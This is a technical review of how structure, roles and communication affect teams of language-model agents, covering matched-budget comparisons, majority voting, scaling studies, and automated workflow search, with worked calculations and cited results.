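# Structure, roles and communication in teams of language-model agents: three ways to improve collaboration, and the evidence for each

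## What can be changed in a team of agents, and how can we tell that a change helped?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and continues it. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives instructions and a task, chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a few lines of code, and receives the result as text. It then chooses the next action, and continues until it returns an answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by four parts: the model that does the reasoning, the tools it can call, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the history of earlier actions and results. The history grows with every step, and once it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, some of it has to be left out.

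A *team*, or multi-agent system, consists of two or more agents that work on one task and pass information to each other. An agent that criticises its own draft and rewrites it ten times is still one agent, because everything happens in one loop with one history. Designers build teams in the hope of benefits such as specialists for different subtasks, parallel work that saves time, and the chance that other agents take over when one fails (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*).

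Two diagrams describe a team. The *workflow* is its executable plan: which agent acts at each step, and on what condition. The *communication graph* has a point for every agent and an arrow wherever one agent reads another's output. In a simple chain, the two look the same because each agent reads only the output of the one before it. They differ if the last agent also reads the first one's notes. A workflow with conditions can run differently from one task to the next, so *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) separates the reusable template, the graph that a particular run follows, and the trace, which is a step-by-step record of what happened and the resources used.

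### One small team, three changes

Suppose a team of three agents, all running on the same model, has to find the cheapest way to ship 340 parcels, given the price lists of three carriers. A planner reads the lists and writes a short summary of how to proceed. A solver reads the summary and works out a total. A checker reads the solver's working and approves or corrects the total.

A designer could replace the chain after the planner with three solvers that work on the plan at the same time, without seeing each other's work. A few lines of ordinary code then pick the total that most of them reached, and the team no longer has a checker. This changes the team's *structure*, meaning which agents exist and the order in which they act.

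The designer could instead keep the chain and change the checker, whose instructions so far amounted to "check the answer". The designer adds a procedure to those instructions (recompute the total by a second method, then confirm that every parcel is under its carrier's weight limit) and gives the checker a Python interpreter to carry it out. The team has the same agents, and the checker reads the same text as before, but its *role* has changed. An agent's role includes its instructions, procedures, tools and decision rights, and the model it runs on.

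The remaining possibility leaves agents, order and instructions alone and lets the solver read the planner's full notes in place of the summary. That is a change of *communication*. It could matter a good deal if the notes mention a surcharge on parcels above twenty kilograms and the summary does not. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the general point with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Call the correct answer $Y$, the full context $C$, and a message written from that context $M$. Then

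$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose the surcharge, but it cannot reveal anything about the answer that the notes do not. It follows that an ideal reader of the notes makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the summary. Real models are not ideal readers. They overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, and Tran and Kiela allow that a well-made message can then serve better than a full record that the model uses badly. So the solver with the full notes may do better or worse, and only an experiment will tell.

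Structure is which agents act and in what order, and communication is which agents read which outputs. Going from one solver to three is a change in structure, even though it adds arrows to the communication graph, because those arrows only connect the new agents. If the three solvers start reading each other's totals before the vote, that is a change in communication.

Some designs change structure and communication at once, so testing the whole design can't show which change helped. In a *debate*, agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The extra rounds are structure and the reading is communication. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separated the two by running the same rounds with agents that saw only their own earlier answers. Revising alone added up to 18 percentage points of accuracy, and the result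 stayed within 3 points of full debate.

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, built a team to plan a four-day trip from Boston to New York on a $500 budget. Its search tool and calculator could either belong to an agent or be separate steps in the workflow. A separate step always runs, but an agent's tool runs only if the model decides to call it. When the instructions offered the tool as optional, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini never called it and produced no valid plan. Rewording the instructions to name the tool as the way to get prices worked.

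Many papers blur this boundary, usually in how they use the word *topology*. Yue and colleagues use "topology" for the communication pattern, but their "workflow structure" includes the agents, their dependencies and the flow of information. For Fang and colleagues, the topology determines how agents connect and communicate, and therefore how they divide and carry out the work. Kim and colleagues separate the pattern of messages from the policy that directs the agents, but note that the two are intertwined in a debate. Some of the confusion comes from the software. Orogat and colleagues define graph-based frameworks, such as LangGraph, as ones in which information travels only along the edges that also set the order of steps, so changing the order also changes the flow of information, and vice versa. When a paper reports a better topology, it helps to check whether the agents changed, or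 their order, or only what they read.

### Why a higher score proves little

Suppose the three-solver version gets 68% of such tasks right, compared with 60% for a single agent. This difference doesn't by itself show that teamwork helped, because the team also did more work. A team of $K$ agents that runs for $T$ rounds makes roughly $KT$ model calls where the single agent makes one, and the bill can grow even faster. On the trip-planning task, with the same model, tools and roles, the LangGraph version took 4 calls and 138 input tokens (a token is a unit of text, about a short word, that providers use to measure and price what a model reads and writes). A version in CrewAI, a framework in which agents delegate to one another according to their roles, took 7 calls and 2,677 input tokens.

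More computation helps even when agents don't collaborate. The simplest way to use it is *self-consistency*, which means asking one model the same question several times, independently, and keeping the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) applies this to step-by-step reasoning, sampling several different lines of reasoning instead of using only the most probable one. The method improved all four models in that study.

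How much should it help? Take questions with only two possible outcomes, right or wrong, and a model that is right 60% of the time, with every attempt independent of the others. A majority of five attempts is right when three, four or all five are right. There are ways to choose which three of the five succeed (ten of them), which four (five), and all five (one), so the probability is

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 \approx 0.68.$$

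That accounts for all of the three-solver team's apparent gain, with no planner and no messages between agents. Voting over eleven attempts would give 75%, and over twenty-five about 85%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, the majority approaches certainty as voters are added, provided each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. If each voter is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time drops to 32% when five attempts vote.

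Real samples are not independent as the theorem requires, mostly because questions differ in difficulty. If the model still averages 60% but is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half, the five-way vote reaches only 63%. With a split of 90% and 30%, it reaches 58%, which is worse than a single attempt. On the harder half, most samples tend to be wrong, so voting makes a wrong answer more likely.

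Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using logs with up to 10,000 attempts per question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Meta's small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time on a single attempt. If errors were independent and answers were either right or wrong, a vote among five attempts would be right about 92% of the time. In the logs, voting accuracy levelled off at 87% as attempts were added, although at least one attempt was correct for practically every question. Voting can only return the model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick call the share of questions on which that answer is correct the *modal ceiling*.

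The two-outcome calculation can also be too pessimistic. When wrong answers are spread over many values, the right answer may win with well under half the votes. On 500 harder mathematics problems, a one-billion-parameter Llama model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, but voting gave the right answer on 45%.

Statisticians have a shorthand for what shared errors cost. Let $\rho$ stand for the correlation between attempts: 0 if they succeed and fail independently, 1 if they always do so together. Then $N$ attempts count for as much as

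$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

uncorrelated attempts, a figure that goes by the name of *effective sample size*. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 independent ones. The formula needs some care. It describes how much evidence a set of attempts contains, and it does not convert directly into the accuracy of a vote. It also depends on what one correlates. Bay and Yearick found values between 0.41 and 0.61 when they pooled questions of different difficulty, and almost exactly zero between separate sessions on the same question.

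Using different models in a team does not stop them from making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on multiple-choice legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

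### What a fair test holds fixed

A gain can be attributed to collaboration only if the baseline had everything else the team had. Matching the model is easy, but tools are easier to forget. If the team's checker has a Python interpreter, the single agent needs one too. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine published studies, traces one of the largest apparent advantages, 96.51% against 57.0%, to a difference in tooling. Prompts need equal effort too, since a team whose instructions went through many drafts will look good beside a single agent with a one-line prompt. The comparison must also account for the search for a good team. In a *PACE* simulation with twenty candidate designs and no real advantage to find, ignoring the search gave a false certificate of improvement 24.6% of the time, while accounting for it gave one 2.0% of the time.

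The information each agent receives is the subtlest thing to change. Messages between agents can add evidence when each agent holds a different piece of it, but when every agent reads the same question, they can only add more processing. When the pieces are split, how well the team seems to do depends heavily on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B four shared clues that pointed to a wrong candidate, and gave each copy two of six further clues that pointed to the right one. After debating, the copies chose correctly 18% of the time. That is better than a vote among five agents with the same partial views (8%), but far worse than a single call that read all the clues (92.5%) and below the 25% expected from guessing among four candidates. The vote is a reasonable comparison if something outside the experiment, such as confidentiality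 or length, keeps the pieces apart, and otherwise the single call is.

That leaves the *matched budget*: both sides may use the same amount of some resource. Which resource has to be named, because equality in one does not bring equality in another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six: tokens spent on reasoning, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools or verifiers. Counting agents is the commonest shortcut and a misleading one. In a debate every agent also reads the other agents' latest replies, so a run with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds costs as many tokens as

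$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples, where $r$ is the share of a sample's tokens that the model writes (the rest being the prompt). The first term counts the calls. The second counts the reading: in every round after the first, each of $K$ agents takes in $K-1$ replies. For five agents and three rounds this comes to $15 + 40r$. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment on difficult multiple-choice questions, such a debate used as many tokens as about 22 single samples, so a five-sample vote would have been a weak opponent.

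A team and its baseline can rarely be given exactly the same amount of a resource, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule for unequal comparisons can be applied to any paper. A result shows that the team is better only if the baseline had at least as much of the resource, and it shows that the team has no advantage if a baseline with no more of the resource did as well. For example, a debate that beats a vote may have won only because it used more of the resource, but if the vote does as well while using less, the debate has no advantage.

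Three baselines recur in the literature. The weakest is *one call* to the model, which confounds collaboration with extra computation. *Self-consistency*, a vote over independent samples, removes most of this confound. A debate experiment can include it without extra model calls, because the debaters' first-round answers, given before they read each other's, are independent samples. Of 123 comparisons in the audit where a team beat one call, 53 lost the advantage against a sampled baseline. Voting needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For essays or programs, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a substitute at equal tokens, in which one further call reads all the samples and selects or combines them.

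The third baseline is *one long-running agent*, which uses the team's entire budget in a single line of thought. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent the full budget of reasoning tokens and divided the same budget among a planner's chain of workers. Kim and colleagues matched the number of iterations instead, so a single agent got more turns than any member of a team. Neither method equalises everything. Tran and Kiela leave prompts and final answers out of the count, and iterations vary in length. A single agent and a team may also use different amounts of the same budget. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, Tran and Kiela found that a single call produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, whereas a team, with its several calls, produced more. They therefore added a second version of the single agent, which was told to analyse the question at greater length.

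Experiments on what agents tell each other need one more control, because longer messages could change a solver's answers through their length alone. Replacing the messages with equally long ones from other questions shows how much of the effect depends on their content.

None of this helps if the difference is smaller than the scatter between runs of the same system. Nitarach ran one unchanged system 21 times on 50 olympiad-level problems and got scores from 34 to 42. A new prompt scored 41 at first, then 38 and 34 in two repeats. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) studied the same problem in teams in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*. They ran Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 simulated customer-service tasks and compared set-ups that differed only in a memory of earlier failures. That memory was still empty, so the set-ups were equivalent. One pair differed by 10 points in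 the first run and by 0 in the second. Another pair differed by a statistically significant 18 points in the first run and by 3 points in the other direction in the repeat. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that the size of this noise did not carry over to other models and benchmarks. Still, seven of the ten recent team designs they looked up had reported gains smaller than the noise in this experiment.

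## When does a team beat one agent given the same budget?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents in a large controlled study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*). It is the final version of the scaling study that the previous section drew on. They kept the prompts and tools for each task the same and varied only the model and the architecture, meaning the way the agents worked together. They tested 260 *configurations*, each of which is one model in one architecture on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, five architectures and six benchmarks would have made 270, but Anthropic retired one of the models before the last two benchmarks ran.

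The benchmarks cover different kinds of work. Finance Agent has questions that a junior analyst might answer from company filings and news. BrowseComp-Plus questions require information from several websites. Workbench consists of office tasks, such as handling e-mail and calendar entries, for which the agent can choose among 16 tools. In PlanCraft, the agent has to craft a given item in the game Minecraft. In SWE-bench Verified, it fixes problems in real software, and in Terminal-Bench, it works on the command line.

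The five architectures are these:

- *Single agent*: one agent works alone in one loop.
- *Independent*: three agents attempt the task without any contact, and a last step joins their outputs together. This step takes no vote and compares nothing, so it is not self-consistency, and a mistake by any of the three can go straight into the result.
- *Centralised*: an *orchestrator*, itself an agent, hands out subtasks to three workers, reads what they return and can hand out more, for up to five rounds. The workers never read each other's output.
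- *Decentralised*: three agents debate for three rounds without a leader, and each reads the other two.
- *Hybrid*: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange a limited number of messages among themselves.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the computing budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but some of their other figures suggest that the teams used more. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Over the whole study, centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. By the previous section's rule for unequal budgets, this makes the teams' losses more convincing and their gains less so.

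### Large gains on one benchmark, large losses on another

The table shows a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst of the four team architectures.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
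| Workbench | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

The average change over all benchmarks and team architectures was −0.3%, but results varied so widely that this average is close to meaningless. On Finance Agent, centralised teams raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, while on PlanCraft, independent teams lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%.

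Individual runs show why. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite into the grid and crafts the item, which takes three turns, each dependent on the one before. A centralised team assigned one worker to search for the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting, which was the only part that was needed. Finance questions divide more naturally into separate tasks. One worker can read the regulatory news while another reads the filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent did these searches one after another and made little progress on any of them.

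The finance result leaves some doubt about the value of teamwork itself. Independent teams, whose members never communicate, reached about 55%, a gain of 20 points compared with 28 for centralised teams. Most of the benefit therefore came from having three agents look at the question. The benchmark scores answers against experts' checklists, so three reports joined together may simply cover more items. The study doesn't include a single agent that ran for as many turns as a whole team, a comparison that would settle the matter.

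Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread. Their *error amplification* factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent ones. The factor is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run's record, of how much extra work failures between agents create, not of how many more wrong answers teams give. Teams gave only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many wrong answers as single agents, which already failed on more than half of the tasks. The order of the factors makes sense, because an orchestrator that reads its workers' results can catch a mistake before it reaches the answer. But once a statistical model accounts for the teams' other properties, the factor has no detectable effect of its own on success.

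### The 45% threshold

The best predictor of whether a team would help was how often a single agent succeeded on the same task. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression equation, a formula that predicts the success rate from the model's general capability, the number of tools, the number of agents and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms set the threshold:

$$0.040\,\log(1+n) \;-\; 0.236\,P\,\log(1+n)$$

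Here $n$ is the number of agents and $P$ is the single agent's success rate. Both $P$ and the logarithm are in standard units, so $P=0$ is the study average and $P=1$ is one standard deviation above it. Extra agents help as long as $0.040 - 0.236P$ is positive, which means $P$ must be below $0.040/0.236 = 0.17$, equivalent to a success rate of about 45%.

In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and the statistics support that caution. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 is −0.074 to 0.155, and dividing both ends by 0.236 puts the threshold between about 0.3 standard deviations below the average and 0.7 above it. A larger problem is that the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and configurations on the same benchmark resemble each other. Allowing for this raises the p-value of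 the term with $-0.236$ from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

Two terms do survive. The first is the single agent's success rate on its own, which has a positive coefficient. Teams tend to do well where one agent does well, which is unsurprising and doesn't show whether the team adds anything. The second combines the single agent's success rate with error amplification, and its coefficient is negative, so spreading mistakes does more harm where a single agent would usually have been right. This second term is the better evidence for saturation, but it doesn't establish a general rule about 45%.

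The 45% threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. That is 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, if a team counts as helping when the best of the four teams beat the single agent. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which solved 65% of the tasks alone and 70% in a decentralised team. This test is generous because each score rests on only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the highest of four scores will often beat a fifth by luck. On average, three of the four team architectures did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench, even though the single agent's 34.4% is well below the threshold. A single-agent success rate above 45% is a fair reason not to build a team, but a lower rate is only weak evidence that a team would help.

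When Kim and colleagues fitted the whole equation to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler equation that used only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added very little. One reason is that each measurement has a single value per architecture, which the equation reuses on every benchmark. Error amplification, for example, is 4.4 for every centralised team.

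The same equation picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a version that used only capability and 20% for guessing. The two results are compatible, because an equation can be wrong about how hard a benchmark is, and so miss every success rate on it, while still ranking the architectures correctly. But the 87% applies to benchmarks that were also in the data used to fit the equation. When Kim and colleagues tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash), it predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three, at 56%. Hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, while the best teams, all centralised or decentralised, scored 48% to 50%.

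The results of that test also depended a lot on the model. The three models had the same score on a general index of capability, but working alone they succeeded on 45%, 36% and 34% of the questions. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score by only 3 points and each Gemini model's score by 14.

### Why messages can't add information

The tasks in that study involve tools and outside sources. Tran and Kiela used neither when they compared teams with a single agent on multi-hop questions, which can only be answered by chaining several facts. For example, to find the year when the university attended by a film's director opened, the agent has to identify the director, then the university, then the date.

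Their theoretical argument starts from the inequality in the previous section, by which a message $M$ that an agent writes from a context $C$ can't reveal more about the answer $Y$ than $C$ does. To get from information to errors, take the best possible method for answering from $M$ alone, and call its error rate $P_e(M)$. Now give a second reader the whole of $C$. This reader can follow the same procedure that the first agent used to write $M$, produce a message of the same kind, and apply the same method to it. (If the procedure involves chance, the reader draws at random with the same probabilities.) The second reader now errs exactly as often as the first. Any error rate that is possible with the message is therefore possible with the full context, and the full context may allow a lower one, because it can contain something that the message left out:

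$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

The proof holds only if the message depends on $C$ alone. If a worker searches the web or runs a program, its message can contain facts that were not in the context, and the inequality no longer applies. The proof also assumes the ideal readers of the previous section, who can extract everything a text implies, however much computation that takes. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, but a message that reads "89 × 97" is far more useful to someone who has to name them in ten seconds.

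Tran and Kiela then compared the two kinds of system on real models, with the same cap for every system on *thinking tokens*, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested the open models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, on questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Their main team had a planner, a chain of workers and a final agent that combined their results. Four other teams worked in parallel or through debate. The table shows the average accuracy of the single agent and three of the teams over all models and both collections. In the ensemble, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

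| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Planner and chain | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models had hardly any room to reason, so Tran and Kiela disregard the results at that budget. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average. At the largest budgets, debate and the ensemble nearly caught up, but the chain did not. The cap is only an upper limit, and the single agent used much less of its allowance than the teams did. It did as well or better with fewer tokens, so under the rule for unequal budgets the result counts against the teams. The closest thing to an exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, where debate reached 47.0%, against 41.9% for the single agent and 45.5% for a single agent told to analyse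 the question at greater length.

They also looked at where the two kinds of system went wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions, both the single agent and the chain were right on 265, only the single agent on 124 and only the chain on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which helped when the single agent had stopped too early, but more often the chain drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. Choosing the correct answer whenever either system had it would have scored 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the chain, so running both could help if a designer can find a way to tell which one is right.

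### What happens when one agent reads badly

Tran and Kiela also tested whether the single agent would keep its lead when the context was hard to use. They ran Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens. In three versions of the test, they took a random share of the text's tokens and either deleted them, replaced them with a blank symbol, or replaced them with random words. In a fourth, they kept the text whole and added sentences on similar topics that had nothing to do with the answer.

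The single agent did better when 30% of the tokens were blanked out or replaced, but the chain did better at 70%. With deletion, the two systems were level at medium damage, and the single agent regained a small lead at the heaviest. The single agent stayed ahead at every level when irrelevant sentences were added, which is probably the closest of the four kinds of damage to a messy real document.

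The chain's advantage under heavy damage can't come from extra information, because both systems worked from the same damaged text and the inequality applies to that text too. The chain must have made better use of what was left, perhaps because shorter steps gave the model fewer chances to follow a false lead. This confirms that a team can win when a single agent reads badly. But the effect appeared only when most of the words were missing or wrong, and the experiment did not include long texts, the usual reason for expecting a single agent to lose track.

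### One agent playing every part

If all the agents in a team run on the same model, a single agent can play every role. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, do this in one conversation. When the workflow reaches each role, such as solver or checker, a program adds that role's instructions to the end of the conversation and the model replies. The program also runs any tools and adds the results.

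A single conversation takes less computation because of the *KV cache*. A language model computes numbers called keys and values for every token it reads, and uses them to process later tokens. If the program keeps these numbers, the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again. Suppose the task description is 2,000 tokens long and each step adds 500. Three separate agents that each read everything so far process 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 tokens, or 7,500 in total. A single conversation processes the first 2,000 and then only the 500 new tokens at each of the next two steps, or 3,000 in total. The saving depends on how much the agents' texts overlap, and there is none if they read entirely different texts.

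Xu and colleagues prove that the imitation is exact under four conditions. Tools must always return the same result for the same input, the choice of the next agent must depend only on what is visible in the conversation, the model must either choose its words deterministically or draw on the same random numbers in both cases, and each step must show the model the same text that the separate agent would have seen. In their practical version, every role can read everything that came before it, which relaxes the last condition and changes the communication, in the terms of the previous section. This matters most for a workflow that votes among several independent attempts, because the second attempt can now read the first and is no longer independent.

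Xu and colleagues found that running a workflow in a single conversation, instead of with separate agents, lowered scores only slightly. They took workflows that AFlow, a program that searches for good workflows, had designed for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and ran them both ways on six benchmarks of programming, mathematics and reading. On five of them, the single conversation scored within 2 points of the separate agents. On the sixth, HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions, the score fell from 72.1 with separate agents to 68.4 in a single conversation. Xu and colleagues also wrote a search program, *OneFlow*, which looks for workflows with fewer agents and longer instructions so that one agent can run them cheaply. Those workflows did as well or slightly better in a single conversation on all six benchmarks.

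The savings are less certain. Running AFlow's workflow in one conversation instead of with separate agents cut the estimated cost on HotpotQA from $1.44 to $0.53, but on the programming benchmark HumanEval the cost stayed at about $0.20. These figures describe an ideal case, because Xu and colleagues couldn't control the caching on OpenAI's servers and instead counted each token of the final conversation once. When they ran the open model Qwen3-8B themselves on HumanEval, the time per task hardly changed. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds in one conversation and 55.0 with separate agents, while OneFlow's took 4.8 and 4.3. The model had more text to process in the single conversation, and caching roughly made up for it.

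None of this works for a team that mixes models. The cache holds one model's internal numbers, which another model can't use, so each model has to read the conversation from the start. More fundamentally, a single model can't reproduce the answers a different model would have given, so a mixed team might do something a single agent can't. Xu and colleagues tried only one kind of mixed team, in which AFlow combined GPT-4o mini with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it gained little. It scored 85.5 on the reading benchmark DROP and 75.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 87.5 and 74.7 for the best workflow with Haiku alone. They treat this as a pilot and expect that a better-designed mixture could do more.

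### Saving time by working in parallel

A single conversation proceeds one step at a time, and this is where a team has its clearest advantage. How much time it can save depends on the task. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, borrow Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel, $s$ workers can speed it up by at most

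$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Five agents can work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one when 90% of the work can run in parallel, 1.7 times as fast at 50% and 1.2 times as fast at 20%. At 90%, the limit rises to 5.3 times with ten agents and 10 times with an unlimited number. At 50%, even an unlimited number could only double the speed.

To test this, they gave sets of twenty programming subtasks, with many or few dependencies between them, to teams of one to five agents. Each team ran on a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When they assigned the subtasks beforehand, the speedups followed the order that the law predicts. The speedup was about 2.2 times on the most parallel tasks, which is below the limit, and there was almost none on the most sequential ones.

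When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, most of the advantage disappeared. The median speedup over all runs was 1.36 with assigned subtasks and 0.88 without, so the typical self-organising team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at once and lost each other's changes, rewrote files a teammate had already finished, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. A slow agent held up the others less in self-organising teams, though, because a faster one could pick up the unfinished work.

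Teams often increased token use by a larger factor than they increased speed. On the most sequential tasks, teams with assigned subtasks used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. Whether a team is better depends on whether the budget limits tokens or time. If tokens are limited, one agent is the better choice on those tasks. A user with a deadline and a task that divides cleanly can reasonably use more tokens to finish in half the time.

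### Anthropic's research system

The best-known report of a large gain comes from a company that sells such a system. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a feature that answers open-ended research questions. A lead agent plans the search and saves its plan outside the conversation, because the model loses the earlier part of its context once the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts several subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. It decides whether to start more, and a separate agent adds citations at the end.

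On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among the subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running searches in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

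The budgets in this comparison were not equal. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says that teams work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

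A team may still do better, because a single agent with four times the tokens would have to fit its searches into one context, and past a certain length it can't. It then no longer has the full context $C$, so the argument from the inequality doesn't apply. Each subagent has its own context, reads a great deal and returns a short summary, so the team can work through far more text than one agent can hold. Separate contexts are plausibly an advantage, but the 90.2% doesn't measure it. A single agent could also summarise its notes as it goes and start afresh, and Anthropic doesn't report how well one with the same total budget would do that way.

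Much of Anthropic's engineering went into preventing the kind of waste that Mieczkowski and colleagues observed. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. After a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear limits. It also added rules to the prompts for matching effort to the task, with one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, 2 to 4 subagents for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents only for complex research.

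Anthropic considers teams a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most programming. Later evidence on programming supports this view. In *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Programming is a harder test of teamwork than splitting up a web search, because two programmers working on the same code can break each other's work.

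Anthropic's later advice is more cautious about using a team at all. *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) says single agents handle most business workflows effectively. For those who have already decided on a team, *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (April 2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work and watching where it struggles. It also warns that some users choose an arrangement because it sounds sophisticated.

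## How do programs search for a better team structure?

Anthropic's advice to start simple and watch where a team struggles describes a search by hand: try a workflow, see what goes wrong, change something and try again. Since 2024, researchers have written programs that run this loop without a human designer. The programs differ mainly in how they come up with the next workflow to try. Almost all of them address the same problem:

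$$W^* = \arg\max_{W\in\mathcal S}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\Big[\,U(W;q,a)-\lambda\,C(W;q)\,\Big]$$

$\mathcal S$ is the search space, the set of all workflows the program could build, and $W$ is one of them. $D$ is a set of validation tasks, each a question $q$ with its known answer $a$. $U$ measures how well the workflow does on a question, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $C$ is the cost of running the workflow, and the designer sets $\lambda$, which is how much accuracy to give up to save one unit of cost. The "arg max" is the workflow $W^*$ with the highest average.

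Suppose a search scores each workflow as the fraction of tasks it solves minus $\lambda$ times the thousands of tokens it uses per task, with $\lambda=0.01$. A workflow that solves 70% of the tasks with 10,000 tokens each scores $0.70-0.10=0.60$. One that solves 66% with 2,000 tokens each scores $0.66-0.02=0.64$, so the search keeps the second. With $\lambda=0$, it would keep the first. ADAS and AFlow, the two best-known methods of 2024, score workflows only on performance.

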